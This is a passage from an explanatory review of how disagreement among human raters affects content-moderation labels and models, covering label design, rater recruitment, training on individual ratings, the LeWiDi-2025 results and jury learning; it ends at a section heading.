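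Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each kind of label and tested them on new items, using people's direct rule judgements as the right answers. Models trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more violations. On average, accuracy fell by as much as it did when the researchers corrupted 20–40% of the training labels or discarded 50–95% of the data. For forum comments, training a small language model on rule judgements instead of feature labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the feature labels and using a larger model improved it by 2.1%. The comment results were noisy, and some comparisons were not statistically significant. These models are tiny by current standards, but because the harshness comes from the labels, a more capable model would probably reproduce it more faithfully.

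It is uncertain why people are more lenient when they apply the rule. Balagopalan told Zewe, in the MIT News report *Study*, that the team had not tested why. One explanation the paper suggests is that raters consider some mistakes more serious than others. Wrongly reporting a feature misdescribes a comment, but wrongly finding a violation may harm a person, so raters would decide close calls in the poster's favour.

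This is relevant to moderation systems such as Facebook's, which learned from reviewers' answers to guiding questions. The gap may be smaller for those reviewers because they knew that a decision would follow. A company could check by asking some reviewers directly whether the post breaks the rule. Toxicity scores carry a greater risk. The 2021 survey by Kumar and colleagues found that raters who call a comment toxic do not always want it removed.

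Balagopalan and colleagues also argue that both of Röttger's approaches ask raters only about features, and never directly whether a post violates a rule. That seems too strong for the guidelines group, because "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" does ask raters to apply a rule, although the question doesn't cover what will happen to the post.

### Wording, scales and reasons

Small changes to the design of a labelling task can also change the labels. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 44,900 human ratings of 3,000 tweets, which an earlier team had collected using five versions of the same task. The estimated shares of offensive and hateful tweets varied between versions with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, or roughly 80 to 100 of the 3,000 tweets. The variation was nearly twice as large for language models given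 12 versions of the task. The share of tweets that models labelled offensive fell by 5.9 percentage points when they received six tweets at a time, and asking them how confident they were also changed the labels. Six of the seven models gave similar answers when they repeated an identical task, so repetition would not have revealed their sensitivity to its design. A company can only discover this sensitivity by trying several reasonable versions of the task.

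A rating scale can hold more information than a yes-or-no question. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus from UC Berkeley asks raters ten graded questions about each comment. According to *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), the corpus's creators combine the answers into a score that runs from strong counterspeech (speech that opposes hate) to genocidal hate speech. The score also corrects for raters who are generally severe or lenient. This helps when a severe rater simply tends to use the top of the scale, but if the rater is severe because most of the comments attack people like them, the correction removes information the company needed.

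Developers who train chatbots often ask raters to choose the better of two responses. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, warn that such comparisons tend to favour assertive answers, and that they hide finer differences even when every rater's choice is recorded. They recommend collecting both ratings and comparisons.

Labels of any kind leave out the raters' reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) compared raters' labels with their written explanations in a task outside moderation, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Explanations were more similar when raters had used the same type of reasoning than when they had only chosen the same label. In moderation, two raters might both choose "remove", one because of a slur and the other because of a threat.

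Raters can highlight the words that decided their label, which is less work than writing out their reasons. Projects usually then take another majority vote, on each word, which can discard evidence that only a minority noticed. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) describes ways to avoid this, such as keeping every word that any rater marked or giving each word a weight. Explanations can also serve as a check on the label. In the Reddit study of implied toxicity, Schouten and colleagues let raters who had called a comment toxic answer "no" at a later step if they could not identify its toxic message.

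### Whom to recruit

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank compare building a dataset to running a survey. The developer should define the population it wants to represent, set quotas for groups within it, recruit through several channels and weight the responses to correct any remaining imbalance. For example, if a group makes up 20% of users but only 10% of raters, each vote from that group would count as 2 votes and every other vote as about 0.89. Weighting can't help if nobody from the group took part, and if only two or three people did, it makes the result depend heavily on them.

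Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited raters unusually carefully for *DICES Dataset*. The raters judged conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For one of the two datasets, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations, answering 16 safety questions on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories, and also recorded each rater's gender. The second dataset has 990 conversations, each with 60–70 ratings from people in India and the United States.

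The team removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings for every conversation in the smaller set. Signs of poor work included answering suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label. The second sign can mislead, because a person who read the conversations and sincerely considered none of them unsafe would also give them all the same label.

Just over 60% of the individual ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A rating counted as "unsafe" if the answer to any safety question was "yes". The dataset also includes a label from an in-house safety expert, which a panel of five other experts checked. The expert label and the crowd's majority vote differed on 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened on only 4%.

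The crowd may have missed dangers, but the experts also write the guidelines that raters normally follow, so their ratings were probably closer to applying a rule. The voting method may also contribute to the disagreement, because a conversation that 45% of raters consider unsafe still counts as "safe", although DICES does record how large the minority was.

The results for demographic groups are less clear. Latine raters agreed with each other most on a standard reliability measure, but white raters agreed most when the researchers counted how many people chose the most popular answer. The sample was also small for a survey, though 104 ratings is a lot for one conversation. Even if the raters were a random sample, the estimated share calling an evenly divided conversation unsafe would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, or about 20 for the 25 white raters alone.

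Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. In the study by Schouten and colleagues, the students who rated Turkish comments agreed with each other far more than the experts who rated Dutch ones. The two groups rated different comments, so this isn't a fair comparison of students and experts, but it suggests that the material can affect agreement more than the raters' qualifications do.

### Do raters from the targeted group see something different?

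People who belong to a group may recognise an insult that outsiders miss, or understand that an apparent insult is harmless. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, tested this with three separate pools of US raters. One pool identified as African American, another as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of the same 25,500 comments from news sites. One third of the comments were sampled for mentions of African Americans, one third for mentions of LGBTQ people, and one third mentioned neither.

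The overall differences were small. The odds that LGBTQ raters gave a more toxic rating were about 1.04 times those of the control pool, and African American raters did not differ significantly from it. Both groups were more likely than the control pool to see threats, with odds ratios of about 1.2 and 1.4, but African American raters were slightly less likely to see insults.

The 1.04 is far below the 1.64 that the 2021 survey found for LGBTQ+ participants. The studies used different comments and questions, and recruitment may also have contributed to the gap. Goyal's raters were aged 18 to 35 and had to answer at least 75% of 50 screening questions correctly. The recruitment company then chose the highest scorers. The researchers excluded ambiguous examples about the two groups from the screening, but selecting people who already agree with an official definition of toxicity could still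 make the pools more alike.

Averages also hide differences in opposite directions. On about 12% of comments, the average rating of each identity pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Some of these gaps would arise by chance between any two panels of five, but chance is unlikely to explain why 71% of these comments mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools' averages matched. Four of five control ratings for "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" were "toxic", while none of the LGBTQ ratings were. For a comment describing homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour, the control pool's ratings were all "not toxic" or "unsure", while every LGBTQ rating was "toxic". These are among the most extreme cases, but they show mistakes in both directions that a model could learn from a general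 pool's ratings.

The researchers also trained a model on each pool's ratings. The LGBTQ model did best on HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech, with a ROC AUC of 0.79 against 0.75 for the control model and 0.71 for the African American model. It did worst on an ordinary set of news comments, with 0.87 against 0.90 and 0.91. Raters from outside these special pools had labelled those comments, so a model that had learned to rate differently from them would score lower.

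More recent work suggests matching raters to particular items instead of relying on broad categories. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed over 205,000 ratings from four datasets of harmful language, using a statistical model that accounts for how severe each rater tends to be. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself. Traits mattered in combination with the text. In another dataset, women gave higher toxicity ratings to comments containing slurs related to prostitution. Maurer and colleagues therefore recommend having many women from different backgrounds rate slurs aimed at women, while less controversial items may need no special panel.

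They also split that dataset's raters into two halves with similar demographics. Only about half of the clear effects in their analysis appeared in both. A company that recruited a second panel with the same mix of ages, genders and countries might therefore get different labels.

A rater may also have relevant experience but not think of it while working through a queue. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Half had personal experience related to the subject, such as being a migrant. Before rating, some read a short story about a local dispute and discussed it with a chatbot. The chatbot asked about their own lives and turned their answers into a short first-person account, which they could reread while rating.

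Recruiting people with relevant experience made no significant difference to the harm ratings, but interviewing raters to prompt them to recall their experience did. The average rating rose from 2.78 to 3.12 on a five-point scale, and the share of "clearly harmful" ratings rose from 9.5% to 17.3%. In a sample of the written explanations, interviewed raters relied on their own experience or knowledge about half the time, compared with a fifth of the time in the other group. Interviewed raters also agreed with one another less than raters in the other group did.

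That can be an improvement for descriptive labelling, if the company wants the full range of informed reactions, but it would be a fault in prescriptive labelling. The posts were artificial and deliberately difficult, and participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The chatbot could also have influenced how participants described their own lives. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the same technique to steer ratings towards a result they wanted.

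### Numbers, privacy, pay and exposure

Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's views on a single item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters. One study they cite had up to 641 people rate toxicity, but on only 15 posts. A company with a fixed budget must also choose between more raters per item and more items. For example, the 36,400 ratings in the smaller DICES set would have been enough to label 7,280 conversations five times each.

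Money is less of an obstacle for a test set than for training data. Balagopalan and colleagues paid $5,616 for 120,000 answers about forum comments, or just under 5 cents each. At that rate, 100 opinions on one comment would cost about $5, which is affordable for a few thousand contested cases but hardly for millions of examples. Maurer and colleagues advise concentrating raters on the items that need them, which would stretch the budget further. It would also address a problem they identify in existing datasets, where many batches of comments are rated only by people from the largest demographic groups, even if the dataset as a whole looks balanced.

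Checking for that requires personal data. Aroyo and colleagues obtained written consent, collected demographics after the rating task and let people decline any question. Goyal and colleagues had an outside company recruit the raters and hold their details, and received only ratings under pseudonyms. Both approaches help, but raters in a small pool could still be identified. The 13 multiracial raters in DICES, divided by two genders and three age bands, average about two people per combination, so anyone who knew that a particular person had taken part could come close to identifying their answers. Publishing broader categories would protect raters better but would prevent some of the comparisons the data is meant to support.

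Pay varies a good deal. Röttger and colleagues paid at least £16 an hour, roughly 50% above the London living wage at the time, while Balagopalan and colleagues aimed for at least $12. Goyal and colleagues relied on their contractor's assurance that raters received the local minimum wage. The *X-MuTeST* team gave raters 150 hours of free access to its computer processors, which has little value to most people who aren't training models. Asking raters for more thought also takes more paid time. Munir's raters typically spent about 44 minutes on a session in which they rated ten posts and explained each rating. The chatbot interview added about eight minutes, and several people used it to describe discrimination or insecure immigration status. Munir and colleagues argue that anyone using the method widely should count this emotional labour as a burden on workers.

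Raters are easier to support when a few are hired for longer. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), a study of how online texts treat the people they mention, researchers hired four raters part-time for eight weeks at $15 an hour, after an ethics review of the risk to their mental health. The raters met regularly with the research team to discuss difficult examples. Four people can't represent a population, so this arrangement suits prescriptive labelling better than descriptive labelling.

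Limiting how much harmful material raters see is difficult when they disagree about what is harmful. Goyal and colleagues offered raters a support chatroom and used Perspective, a toxicity classifier, to restrict exposure, drawing only 30% of comments from those scoring above 0.6. But Perspective's scores were mostly closer to the control pool's ratings than to those of the identity pools. Two of the comments that most divided the LGBTQ and control pools scored only 0.43 and 0.44. None of the control ratings called either comment toxic, while at least four in five of the LGBTQ ratings did. LGBTQ raters therefore had to read some comments that they found toxic but the filter had treated as mild.

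## Can a model learn the disagreement instead of averaging it away?

A company that has kept its raters' individual answers can train a model to predict those answers, including where they disagree, instead of first reducing them to one label. Researchers do this in three main ways, which preserve different amounts of information about who disagreed.

Suppose four raters read a comment that mocks a religious custom. Three consider it acceptable, and one calls it toxic. A majority vote would record only "not toxic", and training on that label would push the model's toxicity score for the comment towards 0.

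### Three ways to train on individual ratings

The simplest method replaces the majority label with a soft label, which is the share of raters who chose each option. Here that is 25% "toxic" and 75% "not toxic". Training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly its predicted probabilities fit those shares:

loss = −Σ (share of raters who chose a label) × ln(predicted probability of that label)

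If the model predicts a 25% chance of "toxic", the loss is −(0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75), or about 0.56, the lowest possible for this comment. A prediction of 5% gives a loss of 0.79, so training pushes the prediction up towards the real split of 25%.

A soft label records what share of raters objected, but not which ones. Suppose that on a panel of four, only Dina objects to jokes about religion and only Ben objects to jokes about disability, and each does so every time. A model trained on the soft labels would learn that each kind of joke offends a quarter of raters, but not that the objections come from two people with different, consistent views. One objection from four raters also produces the same soft label as 25 from 100, although the larger panel is much better evidence of what people in general think.

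Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, keep the raters apart by giving each of them a separate output. A language model first converts the comment into a list of 768 numbers, which serves for all the raters. Each rater then has a small prediction layer that turns these numbers into a probability. The loss adds up the errors for everyone who labelled the comment:

loss = −Σ ln(probability the model gave to the rater's actual label)

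If the model predicts "toxic" with a probability of 0.1 for Ana, 0.2 for Ben, 0.3 for Chloe and 0.9 for Dina, the loss is −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.7 + ln 0.9), or about 0.79. Dina's label adjusts her own layer and the shared part of the model, but not the layers for Ana, Ben and Chloe.

Separate outputs avoid a problem with majority labels. If two posts contain the same insult but go to different panels, one can be labelled "hateful" and the other "not hateful" even if every rater is consistent. Davani and colleagues tested their model on posts labelled for hate speech and on Reddit comments labelled for six emotions. It predicted the majority label at least as well as a model trained on majority labels. Disagreement among its predicted votes also matched real disagreement more closely than standard estimates of a model's uncertainty did.

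However, each rater's layer needs enough labels to learn from. In the hate speech dataset, 18 raters labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each, but many crowd workers label only a couple of dozen. A rater who joins after training has no layer.

Rater embeddings work better for large crowds. An embedding is a short list of numbers that the model learns for each rater. The model combines it with the numbers that represent the text to predict the rater's label, and is trained with the same sum of errors as before. One number might capture how severe a rater is overall and another how strongly they react to religious insults, although learned numbers rarely have such clear meanings. If 50 other raters had numbers similar to Dina's, their labels would help predict her reaction to a new comment. Xu and Jurgens note that this design can handle thousands of raters with few labels each. Jury learning,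 which classifies an item by the predicted votes of a chosen mix of raters, also uses rater embeddings.

When a rater has labelled only a few items, the model has to infer the rest from the labels of similar people. If nobody else in the pool shares Dina's religion, the model may predict a milder reaction than she would have.

A compromise that needs less computation is to group raters who tend to agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured how well each pair of raters agreed, sorted the raters into a few clusters and trained one output per cluster. The method needed only anonymous rater IDs. The best cluster model beat the best individual-rater model on five of the six hate speech datasets where the two were compared, but three of the five gains were under 2 points out of 100.

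Belay and colleagues measured performance with macro F1, which averages F1, a combination of precision and recall, across labels. On the English dataset, the model trained on majority labels scored only 47.4, about what a model would get by calling every post harmless, so beating it by 20 points or more is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers also scored every model against majority labels, so their tests can't show whether the clusters preserved minority views.

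### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

To find out how well a model has learned disagreement, researchers have to test it against the individual ratings. LeWiDi, short for Learning with Disagreements, is a public competition that does this. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe its third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. The 2023 edition included hate speech and misogyny, but none of the four datasets in 2025 came from moderation:

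- Sarcasm: 7,036 replies to short descriptions of a situation, which 872 people rated from 1 to 6.
- Irony: 18,778 pairs of posts and replies from Twitter and Reddit, in nine languages, with yes-or-no labels from 506 people.
- Paraphrase: 500 pairs of questions, which the same four people rated from −5 to 5 for similarity of meaning.
- Inference: 500 pairs of sentences from VariErr NLI, which four people labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other.

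The competition had two tasks. In the first, teams predicted the distribution of labels for each item, and in the second, they predicted the label each named rater gave.

Earlier editions scored distributions by cross-entropy, which can penalise errors of the same size differently. For the comment about the religious custom, predicting 5% "toxic" and predicting 45% are both wrong by 20 percentage points, but the first adds 0.23 to the lowest possible loss and the second only 0.09. For irony and inference, the 2025 organisers used Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual share of each label. A prediction of 40% "toxic" for the same comment would score 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. For the two datasets with rating scales, they used Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale the error lies. If everyone chose 6, a prediction of 5 gets a smaller error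 than a prediction of 1.

For individual raters, the measure was the share of labels predicted wrongly or, for ratings on a scale, the average distance between the predicted and real ratings as a fraction of the scale's length. Zero is a perfect score on every measure. The simple baseline in the table gives every item the most common distribution or label from the training data.

| Task | Dataset | Overall winner | Best team on this dataset | Simple baseline | Random guessing |
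|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Sarcasm | 0.746 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Distribution | Irony | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| Distribution | Paraphrase | 1.200 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 3.350 |
| Distribution | Inference | 0.449 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.676 |
| Each rater | Sarcasm | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.352 |
| Each rater | Irony | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.316 | 0.499 |
| Each rater | Paraphrase | 0.119 | 0.080 | 0.362 | 0.367 |
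| Each rater | Inference | 0.270 | 0.124 | 0.345 | 0.497 |

Gains were small on the irony dataset, which is the most like moderation, with short social media posts, a yes-or-no question and hundreds of raters. The winning team, Opt-ICL, got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that baseline at predicting individual labels. Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable, since people asked twice about hard comments contradict themselves about a quarter of the time.

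Small panels also limit how well anyone can predict a distribution. On irony, Opt-ICL's predicted share of "ironic" labels was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Most items had only about five raters. If 30% of a large population would call a reply ironic, a model that predicted exactly 30% would still differ from a random panel of five by about 17 points on average. Some of Opt-ICL's 21-point error therefore probably comes from the small panels and not the model.

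The paraphrase and inference datasets have only four raters each, and the teams did much better on them. The team twinhter came first at predicting individual raters' labels on both datasets with a fairly small language model, beating teams that used much larger ones. With so few raters, a model gets hundreds of examples from each one. The raters had also explained their labels, and the top three teams all used these explanations.

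The top three overall also predicted each rater's label first and then counted the labels to get the distribution. Predicting individual labels can therefore be a good way to predict the overall split, even when nobody needs the individual predictions. But every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions for new people. A platform needs such predictions if it wants to know how its users would react.

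### Does it help to know a rater's demographics?

Demographic information might fill that gap, because a company can know a new rater's age or race before they have labelled anything. It seems to add little for raters whose past labels are available. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this on 111,780 ratings from the 2021 toxicity survey by Kumar and colleagues, given by 5,002 people who rated about 22 comments each.

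The researchers compared three models. The first had a separate layer for each rater, as in Davani's design. The second added a layer for each demographic group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. The third had the same layers as the second, but the researchers shuffled the raters between groups at random. If real groups did no better than random ones, any improvement over the first model would come from the second model's larger size and not from the demographics.

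The three models had macro F1 scores of 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 on women's ratings, and 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6 on men's. The researchers also tested age, education and sexual orientation, and found no significant difference for any group. Results for small groups are less informative. Scores for non-binary raters had a standard deviation of six to seven points, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit.

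The paper's title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Even if women rate a kind of comment as more toxic on average, a particular woman may not, and her own labels are better evidence of what she thinks. Orlikowski and other colleagues returned to the question in *Beyond Demographics* (2025), fine-tuning large language models to predict individuals' ratings. According to Xu and Jurgens, models trained with demographic information seemed to rely more on signals specific to each rater than on patterns that hold across a group.

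The November 2026 paper *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease) appears to show the opposite. It presents a model, SAJ-MTL, that uses the rater's racial group and the group the post targets. The model learns an adjustment for each rater group and each target group, then adds the two together. This avoids training a separate output for every pairing, some of which account for only about 1% of the data.

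On the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, SAJ-MTL had a macro F1 of 0.65 when people identified the target of each post. A model that received the rater's group as extra words in the text scored 0.55, and one that used only the target group scored 0.49. The gap in recall between the best- and worst-served racial groups was 0.17 for SAJ-MTL and 0.23 and 0.29 for the other two. When software predicted the target instead, SAJ-MTL's macro F1 fell to 0.59, but it still scored highest.

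The difference in datasets can't fully explain the conflict, because Gupta and colleagues also found gains on the 2021 survey data that Orlikowski's team had used. The studies differ more in their baselines. Orlikowski and colleagues asked whether group information improves a model that already learns from each rater's own labels. SAJ-MTL was compared only with other models without individual records, so its results show that it uses group information better than they do, but not that group information adds anything to an individual's record.

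The two teams also studied different traits. Orlikowski's team did not test race, the only rater trait in SAJ-MTL. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which race helped to predict disagreement about hate speech, while gender and education did not. SAJ-MTL also takes account of whom a post attacks. Orlikowski's team had expected group information to help more when the groups modelled were the ones the posts were about.

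Both findings could therefore be correct. A company with a reasonable number of labels from each rater probably gains little from adding their demographics, but without those labels, a rater's group and its relation to the target can help. The LeWiDi results fit this explanation. Opt-ICL gave its model as many of each rater's past labels as possible and found that demographics had a negligible effect. Another team, McMaster, fine-tuned a smaller model on demographic information and found that nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions. A direct test would add two of Orlikowski's controls, an individual-rater model and randomly shuffled groups, to the SAJ-MTL experiment.

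Gupta and colleagues argue that their approach is also better for privacy, because it needs only group membership, not detailed information about each rater. That is true compared with methods that depend on long personal surveys. But a model of individual raters can work from anonymous IDs and past labels, without anyone disclosing their race.

### Do language models reproduce human disagreement?

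A company could skip this training and ask a general language model how people would rate a post. It could, for example, show the model a person's earlier ratings, as in the *PluriHarms* test of GPT-5. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* and took second place in the competition. They gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ten of a rater's past labels and asked it to predict the next one.

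The tested models were good at copying individual raters' habits. One of the four paraphrase raters chose 0 far more often than the others, and the models did the same when predicting that person's labels. But the models often predicted that everyone would agree on seemingly straightforward items that had divided the raters. In one example, someone reminisced about old Indian coins and another person replied, "How old are you?" More than half of the raters found the reply ironic, although nothing in the post gives an obvious reason for irony.

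A larger model doesn't necessarily predict disagreement better. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) tested six video-capable models on 300 posts that TikTok had removed around the 2024 state election in Saxony. Human raters and models answered the same five questions about each post. Raters mostly agreed on whether a post was political, and the largest model in each of the two families did very well on that question, with an F1 of 0.95. Raters agreed much less on whether a post was intolerant, where the middle-sized models did best.

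The researchers ran each model five times per post and compared its share of "intolerant" answers with the share among human raters. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the two shares, so lower is better. Gemma 3 scored 0.17 in its middle size and 0.31 in its largest, and Qwen 2.5 VL scored 0.12 and 0.20. A program that answered "50%" for every post could never score worse than 0.25, so on this question the largest Gemma model predicted the split less accurately than that fixed answer would have.

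One possible explanation is that training models to follow instructions makes them more confident, so five runs produce nearly the same answer even when people are divided. The pattern didn't always hold, since the largest Qwen model did best on two contested questions about entertainment. Today's models are considerably stronger, so these scores may not apply to them. But the results show that a model's accuracy on questions where people agree is a poor guide to how well it predicts disagreement. Asking a model to reason first doesn't reliably improve those predictions. Xu and Jurgens cite one 2026 study in which reasoning did improve them, and another in which long reasoning mostly determined the final answer without making the predicted split more accurate.

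A model can also give an answer that none of the human raters chose. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, call this a ghost prediction. They tested four small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four datasets of violent, hateful, offensive or unacceptable posts. The larger models generally made fewer ghost predictions, but were more confident in the ones they made. That is a problem for a system that sends only low-confidence decisions to human reviewers.

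The rate of ghost predictions depends partly on the number of raters. In the dataset with about 32 ratings per comment, raters used 92% of the available labels on an average comment, so a random guess would be a ghost only 8% of the time. In the dataset on violence, with about six ratings per post, they used 35%, so a random guess would be a ghost 65% of the time. A comparison of ghost rates between datasets is therefore weak evidence about the models unless it accounts for the difference in random-guess rates.

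Lai and colleagues also asked which people the models resembled. They built a profile of each model from its ghost predictions and compared it with the raters in the one dataset with good demographic balance. When the profiles came from the other three datasets, men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa were consistently the least similar group, and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania the most similar. The researchers suggest that the text used to train language models underrepresents African views of what is offensive.

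That may be true, but the evidence for it here is weak. About 21–22% of the African men were among the quarter of raters closest to the model, compared with 28–29% of the women from Oceania. If there were no pattern, both figures would be 25%. When the profile came from the same dataset as the raters, the order of the groups changed from model to model, and for one model 27% of the African men were in the closest quarter. The method also reduces each person and each model to three numbers. The nearly identical results for all four models could reflect similar training data, or a measure too coarse to tell them apart.

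### Whose values does a tuned chatbot learn?

Disagreement also matters when developers use ratings to change how a chatbot behaves. Ali, Zhao and colleagues studied this in a set of experiments, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* at the 2026 AAAI conference. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five chatbot responses to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each response, and they gave different ratings in 85% of cases.

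The researchers used these ratings to fine-tune seven language models with up to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the new responses, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. To see how the treatment of disagreement affected the result, the team prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
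| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only responses where all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that preserving it makes models safer. But averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, even though, like majority vote, it leaves only one rating per response. If three people rate a response 1, 1 and 5, the majority vote is 1, while the average is 2.3, which rounds to 2. Majority vote seems to do worse because it ignores minority ratings like the 5, and a company could avoid most of that loss by averaging, without modelling individual raters. Requiring unanimity did worst, but it also discarded most of the data.

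Toxicity also fell more with finer rating scales, by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it also had less data to learn from.

The training method made the largest difference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several responses, scores them, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. This comparison covers one dataset and one setup of each method, so it doesn't show that DPO is better in general.

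The choice of raters had a smaller effect in this study. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, which is less than the difference between using majority vote and averaging. Training on ratings from liberals instead of conservatives raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on ratings from white instead of Black participants raised it by 0.046.

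These scores don't show which group's model was better, because GPT-4o-mini judged every model by one standard of emotional awareness. Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than white participants had, so the groups probably had different standards. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might suit them well and still get a lower score from GPT-4o-mini. To find out, the researchers would have to ask each group to rate the responses of the model trained on its own ratings.

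### A predicted split is not a decision

The platform still has to remove the post or leave it up, however accurate the predicted distribution is. Fleisig and colleagues point out that models of diverse opinion usually end up producing a single answer, and that the only accepted way to judge that answer is to compare it with the majority label. Davani's team and Belay's both take a final majority vote of their models' predictions, so the other raters still outvote Dina even though the models preserve her view throughout training.

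The four predictions for the comment about the religious custom were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Suppose the platform removes anything that scores above 0.5, and Dina is the only one of the four who belongs to the religion in question. There are several reasonable ways to combine the predictions:

- Counting votes gives one for "toxic" and three against, so the comment stays up.
- Giving each rater equal weight produces an average of 0.375, and it stays up.
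- Giving each group equal weight produces (0.2 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.55, and the platform removes it.
- Giving all the weight to the targeted group produces 0.9, and the platform removes it.

The predictions are the same in every case, and more accurate predictions would not show which rule is right. The threshold is also open to dispute.

The meaning of the split also depends on whether the raters gave their own opinions or applied a written rule. If they applied a rule, the company might do better to clarify it than to keep predicting how people will disagree about it.

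A predicted split is useful even before anyone has chosen how to combine the votes, because it can identify posts that need a closer look and estimate how many people a decision would displease. Gupta and colleagues keep the weights for each group out of training so that a platform can change them without retraining the model. In their own tests, they gave all the weight to raters from the targeted group because, they argued, these people are often better placed to recognise the harm. That is an argument about who should have authority over a post, which can't be resolved using the ratings.

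## Whose judgements should decide a contested case?

Under majority vote, whoever recruits the raters also decides how much each group's opinion counts, usually without meaning to. In the 2021 toxicity survey by Kumar and colleagues, about 74% of the people rating a typical comment were White, and a model trained on their majority labels reflects that balance in any community that uses it. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) wanted developers to make this choice deliberately. Their system classifies a comment by the predicted votes of a jury chosen by the developer or moderator.

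### Filling twelve seats

The team used the survey's toxicity ratings, which run from 0 to 4. Most comments have only five ratings, too few for a jury of twelve, and none of the raters has read the new comments that a platform must judge. The system therefore predicts how each rater would score a comment, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will enjoy. A film service can also use other viewers' ratings of the film, but a new comment has no ratings, so the prediction depends on its text.

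The model represents the text, the rater's groups and the individual rater as separate lists of numbers. A language model trained on tweets produces the numbers for the text. The group numbers cover traits such as gender, race, age and politics. Everyone in a group shares them, so the model can use one Black woman's ratings to help predict those of another who rated different comments. The individual numbers, an embedding like those in other rater-level models, capture how a person differs from others in their groups. A network designed for recommender systems then finds combinations that affect the rating, such as a certain kind of joke with a certain kind of rater, and predicts a score.

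Whoever runs the system describes the person who should fill each of twelve seats. A description can name one trait ("conservative") or several ("Black LGBTQ+ woman"). For each comment, the software then:

- draws raters at random who fit the descriptions
- predicts each juror's score
- averages the twelve scores
- repeats this with newly drawn jurors until it has the averages of 100 juries, and takes the median.

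The median keeps a few unusual or badly predicted jurors from deciding the outcome, but it doesn't correct for a model that mispredicts a whole group's judgements in the same direction, because all 100 juries would share that error.

The system also reports the share of juries that reached each verdict, which is easy to misread as a share of people. Suppose all twelve seats go to one group, half of whose members would rate a comment 0 and half 4, and an average above 1 counts as toxic. Four ratings of 4 are enough, so about 93% of juries would call the comment toxic, although half the group sees nothing wrong with it. Averaging also gives strong objections more weight than a vote would. Gordon and colleagues use a majority vote for yes-or-no labels, and under that rule four objecting jurors would lose by eight to four.

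The jury can change with the subject. In one of the paper's examples, six jurors stay the same for every tweet, and the other six are women if the tweet contains "#metoo" and Black if it contains "#blm". This gives people from a targeted group more say on subjects where their experience is relevant, but not on every subject. Hashtags would miss most of the relevant posts, so the researchers suggest that software could sort posts by topic instead. The software would sometimes misclassify a post and give it the wrong jury.

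### How well the model predicts jurors

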